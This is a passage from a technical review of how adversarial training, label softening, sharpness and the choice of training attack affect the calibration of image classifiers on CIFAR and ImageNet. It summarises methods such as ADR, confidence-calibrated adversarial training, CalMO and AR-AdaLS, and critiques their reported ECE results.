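Dong and colleagues proposed taking soft labels from a robust network trained beforehand, choosing the temperature and mixing ratio by a procedure much like temperature scaling. Wu and colleagues later proposed annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), which does not require a previously trained network. ADR averages the weights of the network being trained, whereas temporal ensembling and SGLR average predictions.

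After every update, ADR moves a second set of weights slightly towards the current ones:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_t + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_s, \qquad \gamma = 0.995$$

Here $\theta_s$ are the weights in training and $\theta_t$ their moving average. At 391 updates per epoch, half of the average comes from roughly the last third of an epoch, so its memory is far shorter than that of temporal ensembling. The averaged network classifies the clean image, and ADR divides its logits by a temperature τ to get the softened probabilities $P_t$. It then mixes these with the one-hot label:

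$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\lambda - (P_t^{(\psi_i)} - P_t^{(y_i)})\big), \qquad P = \lambda_i P_t + (1-\lambda_i)\,\mathbf{y}_{\text{hard}}$$

where $\psi_i$ is the class that the averaged network predicts and $y_i$ is the true class. If the prediction is correct, the difference is zero and $\lambda_i = \lambda$. If it is wrong, the one-hot label gets more weight, which keeps the true class on top. The resulting label replaces the one-hot label in both the attack and the weight update.

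Both settings follow cosine schedules. On CIFAR-10, τ falls from 2.5 to 2 and λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95, so the labels depend increasingly on the averaged network as it improves. Near the end of training, an image might have logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and frog, which give probabilities of 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140 at τ = 2. If the image shows a cat, the label assigns 0.647 to "cat". If it shows a dog, $\lambda_i$ drops to 0.553, and the label assigns 0.575 to "dog" and 0.348 to "cat".

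Because the temperature stays above 1, the labels are generally softer than the predictions used to make them, and repeated softening can greatly lower confidence. Suppose a network with ten classes learned to reproduce its labels exactly and divided the remaining probability evenly among the wrong classes. Its predictions and labels would agree at a true-class probability of about 0.44 with the starting settings, but only 0.18 with the final settings. A real network may not reach these values, since the settings change throughout training and the wrong classes are not equally likely. Still, the calculation suggests that ADR could make a network very underconfident on clean images, 85% of which the final network classifies correctly.

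Wu and colleagues based the method on a comparison of an ordinary ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained (robust) one. They measured entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes. On CIFAR-100 images, most of which belonged to classes that neither network had seen in training, entropy was mostly low for the ordinary network and high for the robust one. On CIFAR-10, the robust network had relatively high entropy on images it misclassified, while the ordinary network's entropy on its errors was spread fairly evenly from low to high. Under 10-step PGD, the robust network's output distribution shifted much less than the ordinary network's, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, even when the attack succeeded.

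They interpret these results as evidence of good calibration, but entropy doesn't show whether confidence matches accuracy. A small shift under attack can even be a problem. Over five runs, their plain networks averaged 82.4% accuracy on clean images and 52.6% under 100-step PGD. For confidence to match accuracy on both, mean confidence would also have to fall by about 30 points. If it falls by less, the networks must be miscalibrated on clean images, adversarial images or both.

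ADR networks had even higher entropy than plain adversarially trained ones. Wu and colleagues report no ECE, in the main text or the appendices, so it is unknown whether ADR brings confidence closer to accuracy. ADR did raise robust accuracy, to 54.9% under 100-step PGD over five runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. The next table compares the methods' accuracies at the best and final checkpoints for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

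| Labels | Measured by | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | *Soften to Defend* | 80.7% → 82.4% | 47.7% → 40.2% |
| Label smoothing, r = 0.2 | *Soften to Defend* | 82.2% → 84.3% | 48.4% → 44.6% |
| SGLR | *Soften to Defend* | 82.9% → 83.0% | 51.2% → 50.2% |
| One-hot | *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* | 83.8% → 84.8% | 47.7% → 41.8% |
| Temporal ensembling | *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* | 82.4% → 82.8% | 50.6% → 49.6% |
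| One-hot | Wu and colleagues | 82.5% → 83.8% | 48.8% → 43.2% |
| ADR | Wu and colleagues | 82.4% → 85.1% | 50.4% → 47.2% |

Temporal ensembling and SGLR nearly eliminated the late decline in robust accuracy. ADR removed less than half of the decline but had the highest final clean accuracy. The papers' one-hot baselines differ by up to three points at the final checkpoint, so small differences between methods from different papers are weak evidence that one method is better.

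### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, also soften labels, but for a different purpose. They want a network to have such low confidence on adversarial inputs that a threshold can reject them. The label therefore depends on the size of the perturbation δ:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \lambda(\delta)\,\mathbf{y}_{\text{hard}} + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1-\min\big(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

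With ρ = 10, the value they used, the label softens quickly as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, the true class's share falls to 0.41 at a tenth of the radius and 0.101 at half the radius, and the label is uniform at the full radius. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with one-hot labels, so the network still learns to classify. The training attack maximises the confidence of any wrong class, because an input with low confidence would be rejected anyway.

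Stutz and colleagues set the rejection threshold to keep 99% of correctly classified clean images, then measured error on the attacked inputs that passed it, counting the worst result from seven kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, their network's error was 68.4% at the ℓ∞ radius used in training (0.03), slightly worse than the 62.7% for ordinary adversarial training with the same mix of clean and attacked images. Against an ℓ2 attack of radius 2, which neither network had seen in training, their network's error was 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for ordinary adversarial training. Without rejection, their network also had a lower error on clean images, 10.1% compared with 16.6%.

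A network can have low confidence on every attacked input and still have a high ECE. Suppose an attack leaves 60 of 100 predictions correct, and the network gives all 100 a confidence of 0.11. A confidence threshold of 0.6 rejects all of them, as intended, but the ECE is 0.49. If all 100 had a confidence of 0.6, the ECE would be zero, but the same threshold would accept all 40 errors. "Calibrated" in the method's name therefore refers to separating clean from attacked inputs. The labels for clean images are still one-hot and do nothing to limit overconfidence late in training.

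### Better calibration or only lower confidence?

Lowering confidence everywhere improves calibration only if a network is overconfident. Ledda and colleagues found that adversarially trained models tend to be underconfident, so softer labels can easily lower their confidence too far. The SGLR results fit this pattern, since calibration improved a lot where the plain network was badly overconfident and got worse where its ECE was only 0.07.

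Soft labels lower confidence, but they also raise robust accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot do. It is less clear whether they improve calibration more than temperature scaling would. Yu and colleagues did not compare SGLR with the plain network after temperature scaling on held-out adversarial images, which would be a fair test. A well-chosen temperature might bring the plain network's final ECE under PGD below 0.10 too.

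Another test is whether confidence separates correct from wrong predictions. Label smoothing does poorly here in ordinary training, according to Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. Across a range of large tasks and architectures, it made confidence a worse guide to which predictions to reject. The gradient explains why. Smoothing lowers the label of the true class by r(1 − 1/K) and raises every other class by r/K. If the predicted class is correct with probability π, its label therefore falls on average by

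$$\pi r\Big(1-\frac1K\Big) - (1-\pi)\frac rK = r\Big(\pi - \frac1K\Big)$$

With r = 0.2 and ten classes, this is 0.17 for a prediction that is 95% likely to be right and 0.08 for one that is 50% likely. Smoothing thus suppresses the largest logit most when the prediction is most likely to be right. The same calculation applies to perturbed training images, although Xia and colleagues did not experiment with adversarial training.

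Results from 2026, also from ordinary training, show that ECE can improve while predictions get worse. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) tested a smoothing method on CIFAR-100 with 20% or 40% of the training labels randomised. ECE fell for two architectures at both noise levels, but accuracy and cross-entropy improved in only one of the four cases. For a ResNet-50 with 40% noise, ECE fell from 0.160 to 0.097 while accuracy dropped from 61.0% to 57.0%. *FedLAS* (2026) adjusts the smoothing in both directions because a network can be overconfident on some training images and underconfident on others.

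ECE can also penalise training on labels that are soft for good reason. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) used data with judgements from 100 annotators. Training on the annotators' distribution gave a higher ECE against majority-vote labels than training on hard labels. Yet its predictions were closer to the full distribution of judgements than those from the best label smoothing (Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.136 compared with 0.175). Adversarial test images may raise the same problem, since ECE compares each prediction only with the original label.

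Studies of adversarial distillation, in which a robust teacher network supplies soft labels for a student, suggest that the effect of soft labels depends on which images get them. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that overconfident teacher labels made students' responses to attacks less stable and brought back robust overfitting. Lee and Chung proved for a two-layer network that confident labels on images the student cannot learn robustly lead it to memorise noise, while uncertain labels suppress this. In their experiments, the teacher's entropy on these images was a strong indicator of the student's robustness. Uniform label smoothing cannot target these images because it softens every label equally.

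## Sharpness and margins: an explanation of how calibration moves during training

Calibration also changes during ordinary training, where researchers have studied it more closely. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) measured ECE throughout standard training of small CIFAR-10 networks and found that it often rises and falls with the curvature of the loss. They explain the link through the margin, the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. They measured ECE only on clean images, so applying their explanation to adversarial inputs is an inference.

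### Sharpness

Sharpness is the curvature of the loss, as a function of the network's weights, in the direction where it curves most. If the sharpness is λ, moving the weights a small distance $t$ from a minimum in that direction raises the loss by about $\lambda t^2/2$. Near a minimum, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance along this direction by $1-\eta\lambda$. If λ exceeds 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it. Sharpness often climbs towards this limit during training, a regime known as the edge of stability, and then falls near the end.

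Exact curvature is expensive to compute, so Morosini and colleagues mainly used Gauss–Newton sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of

$$H = \mathbb{E}\big[J(x)^\top\,(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)\,J(x)\big]$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The middle factor ties sharpness to confidence. With two classes it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. An image that the network classifies very confidently therefore adds little curvature, unless its logits are extremely sensitive to the weights.

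### Correlations during standard training

Morosini and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images, using five optimisers at four learning rates each. Gradient descent uses every training image for each step, and SGD uses a small batch. AdamW adapts the step size for each weight, while Muon rescales each update so that all directions contribute about equally. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short distance in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights.

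Training ECE started low, rose as the network approached the edge of stability, and later fell, much as sharpness did. The table gives the correlation between training ECE and sharpness during training, as a mean and standard deviation over the learning rates.

| Optimiser | Sharpness and training ECE | Sharpness and test ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| SGD | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
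| SAM | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| AdamW | 0.72 ± 0.07 | 0.15 ± 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 ± 0.26 | −0.10 ± 0.28 |

Kernel calibration error gave similar correlations, so binning does not explain them. But any two quantities that rise and fall at roughly the same stage of training will be highly correlated over time. For AdamW and Muon, sharpness was almost useless for predicting test ECE. Muon's training ECE fell to nearly zero while its test ECE stayed high, which Morosini and colleagues attribute to its unusually large margins on training images.

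The link also depends on the loss. When they trained with squared error, which pushes the true class's logit to 1 and the others to 0, both ECE and sharpness rose and then stayed high. Softmax turns those target logits into a confidence of $e/(e+9) = 0.23$, so a network that fitted every training image perfectly would have a training ECE of 0.77.

To look for a cause of these changes in calibration, the researchers compared SAM, which seeks flat regions, with Muon and BulkSGD, which limit movement in sharp directions. BulkSGD does this by removing the sharpest directions from each gradient. SAM kept sharpness low, but its training ECE peaked about as high as SGD's. Muon and BulkSGD had lower peaks, even though sharpness under BulkSGD reached the thousands. The researchers conclude that avoiding steps in sharp directions improves training calibration more than reaching a flat minimum does.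 The ranking was different on test images. In a later experiment with ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, SAM had a test ECE of 0.020, compared with 0.065 for Muon and 0.081 for SGD.

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, propose an explanation for why SAM gives good test calibration. Under a condition on the curvature, SAM's uphill step multiplies the true class's probability on an image by at most $e^{-\rho\|g\|/2}$, where ρ is the length of the step and $g$ is the gradient of that image's loss. From this they derive a lower bound on SAM's loss that is smaller when predictions are less certain. The bound doesn't guarantee that minimising the loss makes predictions less certain, but their measurements are consistent with this explanation. On CIFAR-100, the mean confidence of a large network trained with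 SAM closely matched its accuracy, while the same network trained with SGD was clearly overconfident.

Flatter networks can be worse calibrated at the end of training. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds per method. The networks trained without regularisation were the flattest by all three measures and had the highest test ECE, 0.186. Those trained with data augmentation and SAM were over a hundred times sharper by each measure, and their ECE was 0.014. The Gauss–Newton formula may explain this difference. The unregularised networks fitted essentially all their training images with large logits, so those images contributed little curvature. The large logits also made the networks overconfident on test images, 28% of which they misclassified.

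### Why training and test calibration diverge

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split test ECE into two parts:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \big|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}\big|$$

The second part is the calibration generalisation gap. Across several architectures trained with cross-entropy, they found that this gap never exceeded the difference between test error and training error. This pattern is empirical, and they expect exceptions.

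The main example is a vision transformer trained on 10,000 synthetic images of cars and trucks. After about 600 batches, it was well calibrated on test images, although its test error was still high. By batch 1,000, it was becoming overconfident while its test error was still falling. By batch 4,000, training error and training ECE were near zero, and test ECE was close to the test error, the value it approaches as every confidence approaches 1. When the network saw new images in every epoch and so could not memorise them, test ECE stayed at or below 0.05.

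Carrell and colleagues found training ECE close to zero throughout training, whereas Morosini and colleagues saw it rise and then fall. The networks, data and optimisers all differed, so the reason for the discrepancy is hard to identify. Both groups found that training ECE vanishes at the end of training, while test ECE often stays above zero.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved a version of this divergence for a linear classifier with more parameters than training examples. Its inputs are Gaussian and its labels are noisy, so no classifier can always be right. Gradient descent still separates the training data perfectly, and the weights then grow without limit. At convergence, a gap remains between the predicted and true probabilities, but if training stops at the right time, the gap shrinks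 to zero as the sample grows. The right time depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so the theorem does not give a practical way to find it.

### The robust-margin bound

Write $m(x,y)$ for the margin on an image. The robust margin $m_\epsilon(x,y)$ is the smallest margin that any perturbation within radius ε can produce. For $K$ classes, Morosini and colleagues proved that

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-m_\epsilon(x,y)}\big]$$

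The proof has four steps:

1. ECE averages signed gaps within each bin before taking absolute values, so it is at most the average distance between each prediction's confidence and its outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong).
2. That distance is at most $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. The two are equal for a correct prediction. For a wrong one, the distance is the probability of one wrong class, and $1-p_y$ is the total for all of them.
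3. By the softmax formula, each wrong class's probability is at most $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the true class's logit minus that class's logit. The margin $m$ is the smallest of these $K-1$ differences, so the wrong classes' probabilities add up to at most $(K-1)e^{-m}$.
4. The robust margin is never larger than the ordinary margin, so replacing $m$ with $m_\epsilon$ can only increase the right-hand side.

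Suppose an image of a cat has logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and frog. The margin is 2, $1-p_y$ is 0.156, and the third step bounds it by $2e^{-2} = 0.271$. If the image shows a dog instead and the logits are the same, the margin is −2 and the bound is 14.8. A few confidently wrong predictions can therefore dominate the average.

Gauss–Newton sharpness has a similar upper bound, $2C^2(K-1)\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-m_\epsilon}]$, where $C$ bounds how strongly the logits respond to the weights. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, training ECE also has a lower bound, $\mathbb{E}[e^{-m}]/K$. Sharpness is then at most $2C^2K(K-1)$ times training ECE, so if $C$ stays bounded, sharpness must approach zero when training ECE does. This explains why the two fall together at the end of training. It does not explain why they rise together earlier, when only the upper bounds apply,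 because two quantities with similar upper bounds need not move together.

On test data the bound is usually uninformative. If an attack within the radius can cause a misclassification, the robust margin is zero or negative and $e^{-m_\epsilon}$ is at least 1. With robust error $r$ and ten classes, the right-hand side is therefore at least $9r$. ECE never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative once $r$ is above 1/9, or about 11%. In the 200-epoch adversarial training run in *Soften to Defend*, robust error was 49% at the best checkpoint and 59% at the final one, so the bound was above 4 at the first and above 5 at the second. The bound is also uninformative for clean images with ordinary margins, because clean error in that run was above 11% too. The same is true for Morosini and colleagues' ResNet-20 networks, which misclassified 14% to 25% of clean test images.

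A small bound is also a poor description of good calibration. Take a calibrated two-class classifier and its predictions with confidence $p$. The term $e^{-m}$ is $(1-p)/p$ for the correct ones and $p/(1-p)$ for the wrong ones, so its average is

$$p\cdot\frac{1-p}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} = 1$$

The bound is therefore 1 at every confidence level, even though the ECE is zero. It can fall below 1 only if the classifier is underconfident at some level, as it is on training images it always classifies correctly.

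### CalMO: training for larger robust margins

Morosini and colleagues used the bound to design a training loss, CalMO, that aims to keep margins large around each training image:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(p(x),y) + \lambda_r\, D\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) + \lambda_s\,\|\nabla_x m(x,y)\|_2^2$$

The second term is the one from TRADES, except that the attacked image $x'$ maximises the cross-entropy instead of the divergence. The third term penalises margins that change quickly with the image, since a large margin at a training image is of little use if the margin becomes very small at nearby images.

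The adversarial part is mild. The weight $\lambda_r$ is 0.5, compared with 1 or 6 in the main TRADES experiments. The attack takes three steps of 2/255 from the clean image, so it can change each pixel value by at most 6/255, less than the stated radius of 8/255. Training lasted 10,000 steps, or about 28 epochs. The table gives clean test ECE for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with accuracy in brackets.

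| Optimiser | Cross-entropy | Smoothness term only | TRADES-style term only | CalMO (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.081 (75.2%) | 0.053 (80.8%) | 0.062 (78.2%) | 0.056 (80.1%) |
| AdamW | 0.061 (80.7%) | 0.047 (83.3%) | 0.039 (82.4%) | 0.045 (83.2%) |
| Muon | 0.065 (80.3%) | 0.046 (81.0%) | 0.052 (81.9%) | 0.019 (81.7%) |
| SAM | 0.020 (85.0%) | 0.016 (84.1%) | 0.021 (85.5%) | 0.017 (85.2%) |

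CalMO had a lower ECE than cross-entropy with every optimiser, but its two terms worked better together than separately only with Muon. The difference for SAM is smaller than the variation between seeds. For SGD, the improvement seems to come from higher accuracy. If the SGD networks were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence would have risen from 0.83 to 0.86. On the same assumption, mean confidence with Muon would have fallen from 0.87 to 0.84, so CalMO does appear to have reduced overconfidence there.

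Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently, and it needs no attack. It did better than CalMO with SGD (0.029) and slightly better with AdamW (0.042), but much worse with SAM (0.089), perhaps because SAM already limits confidence. There are no results for CalMO under attack, so its effect on adversarial calibration is unknown.

### Easily attacked inputs and adaptive label smoothing

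The bound gives most weight to inputs with small robust margins, and an earlier experiment found that such inputs tend to be the worst calibrated. Using networks trained the standard way, Qin and colleagues searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that would change the prediction on each clean test image, then sorted the images into ten equal groups by perturbation size.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ECE was highest in the groups that were easiest to attack and close to zero in the most robust ones. Accuracy and confidence were both lower for easily attacked images, but confidence remained higher than accuracy. ImageNet generally followed the same trend, but its most easily attacked group was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set may have reduced overfitting.

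Their method, AR-AdaLS, softens labels more for images that are easier to attack. It sorts the training and validation images into ten groups each and gives every training group its own label value for the true class, starting at 1. After each epoch, it updates the value for group $r$:

$$\tilde p_r \leftarrow \tilde p_r - \alpha\,\big(\mathrm{conf}_r - \mathrm{acc}_r\big)$$

Each group's confidence and accuracy are measured on the matching validation group. If confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.7, then with α = 0.005 the group's label value falls by 0.001 per epoch. The value rises again if the group becomes underconfident, whereas ordinary label smoothing cannot raise it. The method uses attacks only to rank the images and trains the network on clean images.

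The table compares ECE with and without the grouping. The last two columns are averages over many types of image corruption.

| Labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.025 | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Label smoothing | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.081 |
| Adaptive, one group | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.069 |

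On clean images, grouping reduced ECE by less than 0.01, which is within the sampling noise of a 10,000-image test set. The improvement on corrupted CIFAR-10 was much clearer. Qin and colleagues also tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which does train on attacked images, at a small radius of 0.01. Its clean ECE was 0.024 on CIFAR-10, no better than with one-hot labels, and 0.080 on CIFAR-100, worse than with one-hot labels.

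### How much carries over to adversarial training

The closest evidence is in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) tracked sharpness during adversarial training but did not measure ECE. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD for 150 epochs and measured sharpness as the increase in loss on attacked test images when they perturbed the weights. The best epoch was 60, at the first cut in the learning rate. After that, robust test loss and sharpness rose together.

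The robust test loss eventually reached about 4. Giving all ten classes equal probability would give a loss of only 2.3, so the network must have been very confident in many wrong predictions. This fits the late rise in adversarial ECE in *Soften to Defend*. Sharpness and adversarial ECE therefore seem to rise at the same stage of adversarial training, but the evidence comes from two separate runs. Showing a correlation like those in standard training would require measuring both in the same run.

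Comparing sharpness between networks is riskier because rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without affecting its robustness. When Stutz and colleagues rescaled one network this way, its largest curvature changed from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, depending on the rescaling. If rescaling leaves the predictions unchanged, ECE stays the same too, so a given value of the largest curvature does not correspond to any particular ECE. Their own measure avoids this problem by scaling the perturbation to the size of each layer's weights.

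The pattern Carrell and colleagues found may hold for adversarial inputs, because the network trains on them, but there is no reason to expect it on clean inputs. In the two-class Gaussian example, training data are unlimited and there is no generalisation gap, yet adversarial training leaves a clean ECE of 0.106.

Adversarial weight perturbation, which applies an idea like SAM's to the adversarial loss, would be a good test for attacked inputs. Stutz and colleagues found that the gap between training and test robust error at the end of training was 52 percentage points with plain adversarial training and 11 with weight perturbation. If the pattern holds under attack, the gap between training and test ECE on attacked images should be at most 0.11 with weight perturbation, but could be as large as 0.52 with plain training.

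## The training attack: perturbation size, norm and number of steps

Calibration depends on both the attack used in training and when training stops. Kireev and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, varying the perturbation radius and the norm. At the small radii they preferred, adversarial training slightly worsened calibration on clean images but clearly improved it on images degraded by noise, blur or bad weather.

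### ECE at small radii

Kireev and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 50 and 100, and tested the network from the last epoch. They tried seven ℓ∞ radii from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and eight ℓ2 radii from 0.01 to 1. For corrupted images, they used CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the test set at five severity levels. They computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins.

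In each norm they selected the radius that gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images, which was 1/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.1 in ℓ2. Both are far below the usual 8/255 and 0.5. They also proposed RLAT, which limits perturbations by an approximate perceptual distance. It takes one gradient step on the image and on the outputs of several hidden layers, and the perturbed outputs need not be ones that a real change to the image could produce.

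| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE | Corrupted ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 0.029 | 74.6% | 0.166 | 0.113 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 93.3% | 0.039 | 82.7% | 0.108 | 0.065 |
| ℓ2, 0.1 | 93.6% | 0.037 | 83.4% | 0.105 | 0.058 |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 0.040 | 84.1% | 0.099 | 0.051 |

The differences in clean ECE are about 0.01, close to the sampling noise for 10,000 images, and there are no repeated runs to compare them with. The improvement on corrupted images is several times larger.

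Small-radius training seems to have changed calibration mainly by changing accuracy, not by lowering confidence. All the CIFAR-10 networks were overconfident on clean images, with fitted temperatures above 1 and mostly between 1.2 and 1.5. Assuming they were overconfident at every confidence level, mean confidence on corrupted images rose from 0.912 with ordinary training to 0.940 with RLAT, while accuracy rose from 0.746 to 0.841. Under the same assumption, confidence on clean images fell by 0.009, while accuracy fell by 0.020.

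Results on some individual corruptions differ from the averages. With ℓ2 training at a radius of 0.1, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 77.5% on fog and from 76.4% to 63.5% on reduced contrast. Calibration may well have worsened on those two, but the ECE figures combine all corruptions.

AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered images, also gives this benefit without any attack, with an ECE of 0.069 on corrupted images. Adding RLAT lowered the ECE to 0.045, and to 0.013 after temperature scaling.

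### How calibration changes as the radius grows

On corrupted images, ECE kept falling as the radius grew, in both norms and with or without temperature scaling. With ℓ2 training, however, accuracy peaked at 83.4% at a radius of 0.1, then fell to 79.4% at 0.5 and 73.7% at 1. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 it was 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training. Since accuracy at large radii was about the same as with ordinary training, the improvement in ECE there must come from lower confidence.

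For the ℓ∞ results, Kireev and colleagues used a single gradient step at small radii and ten-step PGD at 8/255, so part of any change between 4/255 and 8/255 could be due to the number of steps. This is a minor worry because the ℓ2 results show the same trend.

They give clean ECE only at the selected radii, so how ECE changes between them is unclear. The fitted temperatures suggest that the error reverses direction. Their networks needed temperatures above 1, whereas most released models trained at 8/255 need temperatures below 1. This would happen if memorisation makes a network overconfident at any radius, while the opposing effect in the two-class example grows with the radius. Clean ECE should then reach a minimum at some intermediate radius. But the released models also differ in architecture, training data and choice of checkpoint, so a proper test would vary only the radius and report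 the signed gap.

### ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training

Kireev and colleagues write that ℓ2 training gives better calibration than ℓ∞ training, "10.8% vs 10.5% ECE". This looks like a contradiction, but the sentence simply gives the ℓ∞ figure first. Their tables agree that ℓ2 training had the lower ECE on both clean and corrupted images. (One small discrepancy remains: after temperature scaling, the ℓ∞ figure is 0.067 in the text and 0.065 in the table.)

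A difference of 0.003 on CIFAR-10 is too small to matter. The two radii are also not equivalent, because an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.22, about twice the selected ℓ2 radius.

The norms differed more on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. ECE on corrupted images was 0.100 with ordinary training, 0.094 with ℓ2 training and 0.124 with ℓ∞ training. After temperature scaling, the figures were 0.064, 0.065 and 0.109. So ℓ∞ training made calibration worse with or without scaling, and scaling removed the small advantage of ℓ2 training. The appendix's conclusion that all adversarial training methods significantly improve calibration after scaling is true only of the CIFAR-10 results.

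Temperature scaling worsened calibration on corrupted images for one method on ImageNet-100. The ECE of Fast PAT, an earlier form of perceptual adversarial training, rose from 0.080 to 0.127 after scaling. The temperature was fitted on clean images. The network was probably underconfident on those, so the fitted temperature also raised its confidence on corrupted images, where its accuracy was only 45.2%.

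### Robust overfitting at different radii

Wei and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at ℓ∞ radii of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Robust overfitting grew with the radius and was fairly mild at 2/255. At still larger radii, the loss of accuracy late in training shrank again.

| Training radius | Robust accuracy, best → final | Loss in points | Similarity between classes, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|
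| 8/255 | 47.8% → 42.5% | 5.3 | 25.6 → 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 38.7% → 34.1% | 4.6 | 18.9 → 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 31.3% → 28.1% | 3.2 | 17.5 → 8.4 |

The last column measures reliance on the shared features that Wei and colleagues use to explain robust overfitting. In their account, a network trained at a very large radius never learns many of these features, so it has fewer to discard later. But the final network lost 10% to 12% of its best robust accuracy at all three radii, so much of the apparent improvement may only reflect a lower best accuracy.

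They also analysed a simple model with three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and one that it shares with each other class. Above a certain perturbation radius, adversarial training gives the shared features zero weight, even though using them would improve robust accuracy. Label smoothing raises that threshold. The loss in this model is a margin with a penalty on large weights. It involves no probabilities, so the result doesn't directly imply anything about confidence.

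Wei and colleagues did not measure ECE, so what follows about calibration is inference. In the 200-epoch run at 8/255 in *Soften to Defend*, the late rise in adversarial ECE came partly from falling accuracy and partly from rising confidence. At 2/255 accuracy should fall little, but confidence may still rise, because a network can memorise its training images more easily when the attack is weak. Consistent with this, the networks that Kireev and colleagues trained at 1/255 were overconfident at the last epoch.

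Even so, the resulting calibration error would be limited, because a fully confident network's ECE equals its error rate, which is much lower under a weak attack than under a strong one. ECE could be much higher at 16/255, where the final network misclassifies 72% of attacked images, but the network may also fit its training images less well and so stay less confident. Adversarial ECE at the last epoch could therefore peak at an intermediate radius. Checking this would require ECE curves like those in *Soften to Defend* at several radii, and none seem to exist.

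### Single-step training

Training with FGSM takes much less compute than training with PGD, and it was linked to calibration early on. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell added FGSM inputs to the training data for their ensembles of networks to make the predicted probabilities smoother around each training image. They mainly wanted better uncertainty estimates, and robustness to attack was secondary.

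A single step is enough at small radii because the loss is close to linear over the permitted range, so the gradient at the clean image points to nearly the worst perturbation. Kireev and colleagues could therefore use a single step for most of their networks.

In single-step training at 8/255, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to zero, even on the training images. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is gradual and affects only test images. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) traced the collapse to the network becoming highly non-linear near each image, so that the gradient there no longer indicates where the loss is high. This can happen even in a network with a single convolutional layer. Starting FGSM from a random point does not prevent it, and helps mainly by making the perturbations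 smaller.

The timing of the collapse varies. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), it came at around epoch 30 with plain FGSM and around epoch 180 with FGSM from a random start.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Over the 100 batches in which most of the change happened, it fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to zero, so FGSM was no longer finding the perturbations that PGD found.

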